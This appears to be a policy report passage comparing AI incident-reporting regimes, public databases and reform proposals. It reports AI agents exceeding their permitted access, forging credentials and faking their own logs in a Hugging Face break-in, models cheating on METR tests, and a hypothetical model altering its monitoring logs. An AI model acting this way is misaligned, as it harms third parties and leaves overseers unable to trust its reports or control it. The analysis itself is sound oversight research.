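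The monitor can also list the same event more than once. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. One entry dated 2 December 2026 concerns Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which the company had agreed to in 2025. Lawsuits are especially likely to be duplicated because each hearing or ruling brings new coverage.

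Individuals can't yet report anything to the monitor. The OECD is developing a submission process, and it also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

### How incidents get lost

Before an incident reaches a public database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI failure caused it, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach someone who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats these steps as six successive filters and argues that their biases multiply.

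A modest bias at each filter can have a large combined effect. Suppose that each filter lets through 90 percent of incidents involving English-speaking customers of a famous company and 70 percent of incidents involving other people. About 53 percent of the first group would reach the database, but only 12 percent of the second.

The databases lean towards rich, English-speaking countries. In AIAAIC, another public collection, 46.9 percent of incidents were from the United States, 6.5 percent from the United Kingdom and 5.9 percent from China, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that reliance on the media also over-represents large companies.

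Editors can correct some of this by searching more thoroughly. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes searching Kosovo's local news after noticing reports of manipulated videos around its election. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The local press had already reported these incidents. Atherton's previous roundup described similar searches elsewhere in the Balkans. Atherton cautions against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs, since they partly depend on where an editor happened to search.

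*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the two databases and the OECD's monitor. The collection probably under-counts slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot or gradual persuasion by one, because they rarely produce a single event that a journalist can write about. It also contains no child's own account, since every case came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. An open public channel could help because a parent could use it without first finding a lawyer or a reporter.

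The record can also come too late to serve as a warning, though it can still help historians and lawyers. A patient had a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, and an AI-enabled navigation system was allegedly a factor. The case did not enter the AI Incident Database until mid-2026.

### What outsiders have added

Engineers have learned less from the databases than their founders hoped, because news articles seldom explain how a system failed. Richards and colleagues describe one study that did extract detailed lessons from public documents. It analyzed the first pedestrian death in a crash with an autonomous vehicle and identified 24 sources of risk, but it could draw on official investigators' reports, which do not exist for most AI incidents.

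Companies have done little to supply the missing detail. In 2023 the database's editors began marking public responses from those responsible, and by March 2025 only 5.8 percent of new incidents since then had received one. McGregor blames liability, because a written account of how a product hurt someone can become evidence in a lawsuit. This discourages the companies that best understand a failure from documenting it. McGregor advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That may well make products safer, but it would leave outsiders as dependent on news coverage as before.

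The public record is better at revealing harms that no developer would report. Scams and impersonation were the largest group, with 27 of the 148 entries from mid-2026. A criminal who clones someone's voice will not file a report, and the maker of the cloning software may never hear about the crime. Richards and colleagues also found that deepfake cases, where the developer and user were often unknown, prompted the most demand for new laws. Incidents involving the big technology companies, which anyone could identify, often got little or no formal response. They also found tentative evidence that organisations got more substantial responses than individual users did.

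Most of these cases are unlike the incidents the state laws cover. Only 11 of the 148 entries were in the group for AI agents, hacking and related misuse, and few of those would qualify as critical safety incidents. The other 137 contain little evidence about whether frontier models were escaping their developers' control.

Outsiders have contributed much more when they had technical evidence of their own. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. Four independent researchers traced thousands of edits on a German wiki to OpenAI's agents. In both cases, someone outside OpenAI had logs to examine. When an agent misbehaves entirely inside a laboratory, nobody outside has logs, so public reports cannot substitute for the developer's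 own reports.

Changes in the number of public reports are also hard to interpret. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted coverage into 14 themes and found attention growing for some, falling for others and fluctuating for the rest. If reports about child safety double, the harm may have doubled, or editors may have become more interested in the subject.

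### A common form for reports

Reports from different sources are easier to combine if they contain the same information. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the OECD by Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), proposes a form that governments could adopt and anyone could fill in. They collected 88 possible items from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the systems and added 19 that covered important gaps. Only seven of the 29 items are compulsory.

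| Compulsory | Some of the optional items |
|---|---|
| Title | Date the incident first occurred |
| Description | Country |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Name and version of the AI system |
| Information about the submitter | Organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Supporting material | Whether several AI systems interacted |
| Severity | Number of people affected, deaths or financial loss |
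| Type of harm | Steps to reproduce the incident |

The form suits outsiders much better than California's. The pharmacy's customer could tick "I am a user of the related AI system", choose physical harm and attach a photograph of the screen. California would ask the same person to explain why the event met a legal definition and to say whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

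Because the framework's list of compulsory items is short, a report can omit the date, the country and the name of the system, which makes it hard for an authority to tell whether two reports describe the same event. Requiring these details would exclude people who don't know them, so it may be better to ask for them and accept "unknown" as an answer. The framework lets authorities make more items compulsory. The compulsory information about the submitter could also put off people who need anonymity, such as a customer service worker reporting their employer's chatbot.

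The framework is a data format and does not oblige anyone to read the reports that arrive. But McGregor credits it with starting work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and at the International Organization for Standardization.

### Reporting a flaw before anyone is hurt

A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards has found a flaw that may not have caused an incident yet. Computer security has long-established customs for reporting such flaws. The researcher tells the company privately, the company gets time to fix the flaw, and the details become public afterwards. A shared catalogue gives each known vulnerability its own number, so people can tell they are discussing the same one.

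Advocates of outside testing want AI companies to accept reports of all kinds of flaws in this way, including dangerous advice and discrimination as well as security holes. They also want a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules. California's Act gives outside researchers no such protection. A company's promise would remove much of the legal risk, but only legislation could bind other companies or a prosecutor.

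AI flaws are also harder to describe than most software bugs. A model may give a dangerous answer once in 50 attempts, or stop giving it after an unannounced update. A useful report therefore needs the exact prompts, the date, the number of attempts and, preferably, the model's version.

McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, because they already know how to coordinate security data and face less political resistance there. This is realistic, given that the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which collects reports of dangerous products in the United States, had to fight for the power to publish hazard data, and opponents still contest that power. But a government that collected only security incidents would have no way to take a report about the pharmacy's customer, who got a dangerous answer from a chatbot that nobody had attacked.

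### Do open models and agents make outside reports necessary?

The Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University published a memo on New York's RAISE Act in October 2026. Matias and Zhang (2026) summarize the memo in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* and argue that AI now urgently needs independent incident reporting. In their most worrying example, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

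Matias and Zhang's most convincing argument is about open models. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers. If a criminal used such a copy to attack a hospital, a duty to report that starts when the developer discovers an incident might never take effect. The hospital, its internet provider or a security company would see the attack. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which means companies that host and deploy models as well as the public.

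Agents add to the problem because so many people now run them. People had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and Meta's agent system, Muse, quickly passed four million users after its September release. A handful of developers can't monitor everything those agents do to other people's websites and accounts.

The case against computing thresholds is only partly right. Matias and Zhang propose looking at a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. The false tip that an agent sent to the Philadelphia police supports their proposal, since one of Anthropic's smaller models wrote it. But the Hugging Face break-in probably fell outside California's law because of the law's short list of reportable incidents, not its computing threshold. If New York changed its threshold but kept its own list, a similar attack could still go unreported.

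They also argue that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own logs, so evidence from outside the developer is valuable. That evidence can also be tampered with, because the same agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face.

Matias and Zhang write that no standards exist for AI incidents, but the OECD's framework is at least a common format. Four days after they published, three American agencies also issued their own definitions of incidents involving AI agents, though companies are free to ignore both the framework and the definitions. The summary also says the New York law requires regular audits, but the final version does not. New York already lets the public report incidents, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial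 Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains, but only those that meet the legal definition.

### The work of reading reports

Checking public reports takes far more work than receiving them. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget for the AI Incident Database, which had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and whose editors had annotated over 5,000 reports by hand. Hosting costs were rising, and McGregor was looking for sponsors among companies that sell AI risk and compliance services. Sponsors would get direct input into the database's development. Companies that sell protection against AI incidents benefit when incidents look common, so this arrangement shows why Matias and Zhang ask for strong rules on conflicts of interest in incident reporting.

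Whether a public authority can read every report depends largely on how many it receives. If a state received 400 public reports a year and spent half an hour on each, one person could do a first reading of them all in five weeks. At 50,000 reports a year, the same reading would take about 14 people working full time. California made the review of public reports optional, which is easy to defend at 50,000 a year but not at 400.

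Software can do some of the sorting. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the tracker uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database, and that its staff compared eight models with two expert reviewers to see whether the models were consistent enough. A model could group similar reports and move those that mention an injury to the top. A person should still read everything the model marks for discarding, or at least a regular sample, because unusual reports are the easiest to misfile and the most likely to describe something new.

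The value of duplicate reports depends on their source. The 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues studied had 4,743 reports between them, about five each, and one incident had 58. Reports from 58 strangers who each describe the same dangerous answer are strong evidence of a pattern, even if none of them can prove what caused it, while 58 articles that repeat the same press release add almost nothing. An authority can tell the difference only if it records whether each person reporting saw the event or read about it.

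Counts of reports also leave out how often people used the system without trouble. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* lists Tesla as the most frequent deployer in the AI Incident Database, with 39 incidents. Nobody can infer from this that Tesla's systems were more dangerous than a rival's without knowing how many cars were on the road and how far they drove.

### Devices, vehicles and the unknown model

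Regulators of medical devices and road vehicles in the United States have long taken reports from both companies and the people who use their products. Device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, while patients and clinicians may report voluntarily. The agency publishes both kinds of report in a searchable database. Car owners can report defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which in 2021 also ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In 2022, complaints from hundreds of owners led the agency to open an investigation into Tesla cars that braked for no apparent reason.

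Those complaints were useful because each owner knew which car had braked. A regulator could group them by model and year and compare the number in each group with the number of such cars on the road. Medical implants and pumps also carry a maker's name and usually a serial number. Reports about cars or medical devices don't prove a cause, but a regulator can learn from them whom to question and which product to examine.

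People who deal with AI often lack even that much. Two entries from November 2026 in the AI Incident Database show the contrast. In one, an autonomous bus hit a stone wall in the Japanese city of Toyooka. The city could publish the time to the minute, the bus stop, the number of people on board and that nobody was hurt. It did not yet know the cause, but it knew which vehicle to inspect.

In late October, AI agents attempted to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and interacted with its staff. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, was running the agents and identified them as publicly available frontier models. Epoch AI published a report but named no model or developer, because it had not independently verified which were involved. Epoch AI had technical staff, its own records and Trajectory Labs' cooperation. An ordinary victim would have none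 of these and, like the police in Philadelphia, might not know that an AI was responsible.

A report like Epoch AI's could still warn other organisations and reveal an attack that no developer had mentioned. But whoever received it would have to ask Trajectory Labs which models it had used before asking any developer for an explanation.

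## The same events under each law, and proposals for change

The table below compares the three state laws, the EU's rule for general-purpose models and Representative Moran's federal bill, which Congress has not passed.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (Article 55 and the Code of Practice) | Moran bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | Same as California | Same as California | A serious incident, which requires harm; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Evading human control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses |
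| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers that the Commerce Department designates |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT | The emergency agency and the Attorney General | The AI Office | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Deadline and starting point | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief |
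| Public route | Same portal as developers | Same mechanism as developers | Same mechanism as developers | No incident form, and the complaints tool excludes this duty | None |
| Duty to read public reports | None | None | None | None for incidents with models | None |
| Secrecy | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt | Exempt | The AI Office keeps reports confidential | Exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws |
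| Highest penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $2 million per violation, counted daily |

The bill's full text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, goes further than Moran's announcement. Only the full text mentions the near misses, and under it a company that substantially modifies another developer's model could also have to report.

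### Three invented events

Suppose a large developer sells access to its frontier model in all three states and in Europe, and has signed the EU's Code. Suppose also that Congress has passed the Moran bill and the Commerce Department has designated this developer. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer learns of three unrelated events.

| What the developer learns | California | New York and Illinois | EU, under the Code | Moran bill |
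|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief has copied the model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 6 March, though the legal duty is disputable | 8 March |
| The model, doing routine work inside the company, has altered the logs that staff use to monitor it | 16 March, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | 4 March, on the same condition | Probably no report | 8 March |
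| An agent built on the model has cost a bystander $40,000 | No report | No report | 16 March, if the loss is serious harm to property | 8 March, if the agent evaded controls or gained unauthorised access |

The theft is probably the most dangerous of the three events, but none of the states would learn of it from a developer report, because their laws make stolen weights reportable only after a death or injury. The Moran bill would cover the theft, as well as a failed attempt that had a credible prospect of success.

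If the developer had not noticed the theft, a researcher might see the weights for sale on a criminal forum. The researcher could fill in any of the state forms but could not truthfully explain why the event qualified. Telling the developer would be more useful, because the deadlines under the Code and the bill start when the company learns of the theft.

A covered employee in California could warn the Attorney General about the theft before anyone was hurt, if they reasonably believed it created a catastrophic danger. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, points out that the Act makes a loosely defined group of employees, rather than the company, responsible for disclosing such dangers. The state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for failing to report an incident, though the employee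 can also sue for damages.

The altered logs are easier to classify than the faked logs in the Hugging Face case. Nobody was testing the model, so the state laws' exclusion for evaluations doesn't apply. But the developer must still decide whether the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model deleted a record of reading files it had no permission to open, the company's lawyers could argue that this does not materially increase the risk of 50 deaths. The Moran bill has no such condition for deception. Under EU law, the event is probably not a serious incident, because it harmed nobody. Outsiders would be unlikely to find out about the altered logs.

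For the third event, suppose the agent deleted a small online shop's stock records and the owner lost $40,000 in orders. Under the Moran bill, the size of the loss is irrelevant. If the agent broke into the shop's system, the developer would have to report it. If a supplier had given the agent a valid login and the agent misunderstood its instructions, the developer probably would not. The EU's definition covers property, but it is unclear whether $40,000 is serious harm, since that loss might ruin a small shop but barely affect a large retailer.

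The shop's owner has the best reason to report but would gain little from it. The state forms are for critical safety incidents, which this is not. The EU's complaints tool would help only if the agent's provider had broken one of the Act's rules on AI systems. If there was a break-in, the owner could report it to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The owner could also sue under ordinary law, but not under New York's Act or, as the technology supplier Carahsoft notes, Illinois's. Before suing the developer, the owner would have to find out whose model the agent used.

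The company could have all three events in one morning and report none of them to any state if it decided that the altered logs did not show enough catastrophic risk to require a report.

### China and South Korea

China's general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, could cover some of the same events. Companies that operate networks in China must report sufficiently serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within four hours, or within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure. Individuals can report incidents through the 12387 hotline. The rules apply when networks, systems or data are harmed, so a developer might have to report the theft of model weights even if no one had been injured. Altered logs inside a laboratory would be much less likely to qualify.

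South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to the most capable models. Developers whose systems exceed a computing threshold must manage risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. These duties are closer to the safety frameworks that American states require than to the incident reports they require. The Act sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting a particular incident with such a model.

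### Near misses

The most detailed proposals for change come from GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the research organisation published in September 2026. It recommends that governments:

1. require reports of near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
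4. make it easier to trace agents to their developers
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours that encourage candid, early reports
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry

The case for including near misses is that a government can still act on them. Arnold and Llerena also criticize the current laws because a developer must know whether an event involved deception or increased catastrophic risk before it has to report, even though a report is supposed to help people find that out. They would require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected behaviour or a failed security measure. Developers would have to report theft of weights and loss of control even without harm. Arnold and Llerena consider such a broad requirement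 reasonable because the reports are short.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues against this in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It accepts that near misses can be important for safety but prefers voluntary channels for them. It argues that broad definitions could produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. Mandatory reporting, in its view, could also make companies less willing to share early warnings voluntarily.

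The worry about the volume of reports is realistic. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. The Moran bill covers cases where a model tries to deceive its operators or get around safeguards. If every such case counted, a company that ran millions of tasks could have to send the Commerce Department thousands of reports.

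The Forum's confidence in voluntary sharing is less convincing. Its members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements. But so far the companies share this information among themselves, and the Forum is still exploring how to share with governments. Its paper also came out two months before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic were both members, yet Anthropic searched its old test logs only after OpenAI's public announcement.

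The Moran bill usefully limits which near misses a developer would have to report. A near miss would count only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it. Suppose an AI agent sends a destructive command to a water company. The near-miss rule would not apply if the developer's filter blocked the command, but the developer would have to report the incident if the command failed because the water company happened to be replacing its computers that day.

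The drawback is that the government would not learn how often the safeguards were needed. A filter that has to stop 500 destructive commands a year, rather than one, may soon miss one. Hoefer argues that a large collection of near misses could show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. Legislators could get this information as periodic totals by adding a count of blocked attempts to the risk summaries that large developers already send the states.

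### Incidents during testing

Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. A company's internal models are often more capable than the ones it sells, and staff may run them with fewer safeguards. A law that focuses on released models would therefore miss some of the most dangerous ones.

The objection is that good tests are meant to produce alarming results, and a company that had to report every one might design gentler tests. Arnold and Llerena similarly recognise that if a duty to report arises only when a company assesses a risk, the company has a reason not to assess it. They suggest minimum requirements for the assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reports by testing less.

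A narrower exclusion for evaluations can also help. The Moran bill's exclusion is narrower than the one in the state laws and would apply only if the evaluation alone caused the behaviour, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour did not indicate what the model would do in deployment. OpenAI would have had trouble meeting all three conditions after the Hugging Face break-in, because its test was not meant to elicit an escape.

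A simpler rule would require a report whenever a test affects someone outside the company or an agent leaves its test environment. Deception staged within a contained test would not have to be reported. Developers could avoid reports by containing their tests properly, so they would have little reason to weaken them.

### How many developer reports could an authority handle?

Broader triggers would probably still produce a manageable number of developer reports, as long as the definition excluded trivial tricks. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. The number has probably grown, but few companies can afford to train such models. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, close to the total that California attributes to OpenAI's tests, an authority would receive 800 reports a year. If each report took one working day to review,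 about four people could review them all.

Finding four people who can understand the reports is the harder problem. LawAI recommends that Cal OES and the Attorney General get access to specialised expertise and work closely together. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a mechanism for receiving reports does not give an authority the ability to act on them, and recommends building up both at the same time.

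This is a good argument for hiring staff but a weak one for keeping the definition narrow. Missing a warning, such as the takeover of OpenAI's internal server before the Hugging Face break-in, could do far more harm than having an official spend a few hours on an unnecessary report.

Short deadlines need not produce careless reports either. The Forum warns that a deadline can be unrealistic if the company must know the root cause by then. Arnold and Llerena would allow a simple notice first and a thorough report after the company has dealt with the incident. Federal proposals have moved towards a faster first notice. The deadline fell from 15 days in the Great American AI Act to 72 hours in the later FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the website LessWrong.

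### What the public may report, and who must read it

All three states apply the same definition to the public as to developers. This is simple, and it keeps an emergency office from having to handle complaints about every bad chatbot answer. A lower threshold could also attract false accusations from competitors or angry customers, which officials would have to spend time on.

There is little reason for developers and the public to have the same reporting threshold. Developers need a precise definition because they can be fined for failing to report. Members of the public have no duty to report and face no fine, so a vague threshold does them no harm. They also usually see only one piece of a larger event, and only someone who read all the reports could see the pattern.

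LawAI worries that the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries will discourage employees from raising concerns, because nobody can calculate such a risk precisely. New York's general whistleblower law covers a danger of significant harm to even one person. Members of the public can't calculate the risk either, so a form could invite them to report an AI system that injured someone, caused a substantial loss or seemed to be acting without permission. The shop's owner could then file a truthful report. Matias and Zhang also recommend infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome, since New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting.

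A lower threshold would be of little use if nobody read the reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues ask how to triage incidents, which will be more urgent if incidents become more frequent, as they expect. The law could require an authority to give every public report an initial reading and to investigate only those that seem serious.

Suppose a state receives 10,000 public reports a year. A first reading of five minutes each would take about 830 hours. A closer look at 500 of them, at three hours each, would take another 1,500 hours. One full-time and one part-time employee could do this work. If a campaign or a piece of software generated a million reports, a law could let officials read only a sample of the near-identical ones.

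If officials had a duty to read reports, they might pass on too many warnings to protect themselves, because after a disaster journalists and lawyers would look for the one ignored report that predicted it. That is still better than the present arrangement, in which an official can avoid blame by never opening the report.

### Independent investigation

GovAI considers voluntary investigations useful but too limited, because those like the one OpenAI allowed after the Hugging Face break-in left important questions unanswered. California's law would not have required an investigation even if the incident had met its threshold, and GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent one either.

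A short report cannot answer the questions that Arnold and Llerena consider important: how hard it was for the agents to escape from the test environment, what instructions they had, whether there were earlier warnings, and how quickly the company told those affected. Authorities often won't know what to ask until after the event, so they will need powers to demand information.

Companies have reasonable objections. An investigator would see trade secrets and possibly details of unfixed weaknesses. Few people have the skills to investigate, and many of them work for developers or depend on developers for access to models. An investigation could also distract engineers who are still trying to contain the incident.

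Governments can meet most of these objections by investigating rarely and waiting until the danger is over. Preserving the evidence until then is harder. The three state laws don't require a developer to keep an agent's logs after an incident. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, and the voluntary federal practices already recommend tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did. Without good logs, even an independent investigation may fail. Matias and Zhang warn that scientists have no reliable way to stop models from misleading investigators.

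### Candid reports and lawsuits

Companies have a reason to put as little as possible in their incident reports. As Hoefer points out, a candid report that helps prevent the next incident could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew.

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences of reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy research institute IAPS, proposed protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements, which would let a government check whether they produce better reports.

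The Moran bill would create a broad safe harbour. It would keep a developer's reports out of court and stop federal, state and local governments from using the information in them to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. Agencies could still use the information to prevent or respond to a danger, and the Commerce Department could use it to enforce the reporting duty. The developer would also remain liable for the incident if someone proved the case with information obtained independently of the report.

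The last exception is essential for the shop's owner. Suppose the developer admits in its report that engineers had known since January that the agent ignored access limits. The owner could not use the report in court but could still obtain the engineers' January emails, because they existed before the report. But the report would be secret, so the owner might never learn that there was a reason to sue.

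The restriction on governments is more troubling. If a developer disclosed 50 escapes, a state attorney general could not rely on that disclosure to sue. The attorney general would have to find the same facts elsewhere, and the company's lawyers would probably argue that the report had led the office to them. The restriction might also stop a regulator from tightening the rules for a developer whose reports showed that its safeguards didn't work.

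A narrower safe harbour would protect the company's written analysis of its mistakes but leave the underlying facts available to courts and regulators. Judges could also reduce penalties for companies that report promptly. For a voluntary system, IAPS suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. This would reward candour without taking evidence away from victims, though a very rich company might not care much about the deposit.

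### Publication and secrecy

Publishing every report immediately would be a mistake, since attackers could learn from some of them how to exploit a weakness that the developer had not yet fixed. Companies may also be more candid if their reports are kept secret. Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need clear assurances of confidentiality and suggest letting them combine and anonymise some information.

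They also warn that a report has little value in a state agency with limited authority to act on it. After the Hugging Face break-in, people outside government asked many of the most useful questions, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors. If OpenAI had sent only a confidential report, those people could not have contributed.

The American laws make little use of delayed publication, the obvious compromise. A state could release a redacted report once the developer had fixed the weakness, or after a year unless the developer showed that publication was still dangerous. It could publish summaries sooner, with enough detail for other developers to check their own systems. The states' yearly reports will contain only aggregated information, which may be too general for such checks.

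Governments could share more information with each other in the meantime. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries under an agreement. A report to the EU about an American company's model could then reach American officials who had no right to demand one themselves.

### Tracing an agent to its developer

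GovAI's recommendation on attribution addresses the problem that victims often don't know whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face had this problem, and the shop's owner would too.

Agents could show each website they visit a digital identifier that names their developer. Developers could also keep records that let them answer simple questions from an authority, such as whether any of their agents contacted a certain shop on 26 February. Either method would help an official who receives a public report decide which company to question.

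The main civil liberties concern is that a system for tracing agents could also trace the people who use them. If someone's agent looked up an abortion clinic or a lawyer, an identifier linked to that person would leave a record on every site the agent visited. An identifier that names only the developer would reveal much less, and the law could require a court order before the developer disclosed the user's identity.

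Attribution also fails in some of the most serious cases. A criminal running an open model can remove the identifier, and an agent that has escaped its developer's control might do the same. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already forged administrator credentials at OpenAI. Identifiers would be most useful for ordinary accidents like the one at the shop, where nobody was trying to hide. After an escape, developers' own records are more likely to help, if the agents have not altered them.

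### Which changes could come first

Some of these changes need no new law. Cal OES could read every public report, and New York's DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to promise replies and require fuller accounts from developers. Changing the definition of a critical safety incident would almost certainly require legislation in each state.

Moran's bill will lapse when the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and someone would then have to reintroduce it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win large majorities in both chambers. Those majorities could matter because President Trump has opposed binding AI regulation and can veto a bill. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least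 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, so an override would need some Republican votes.
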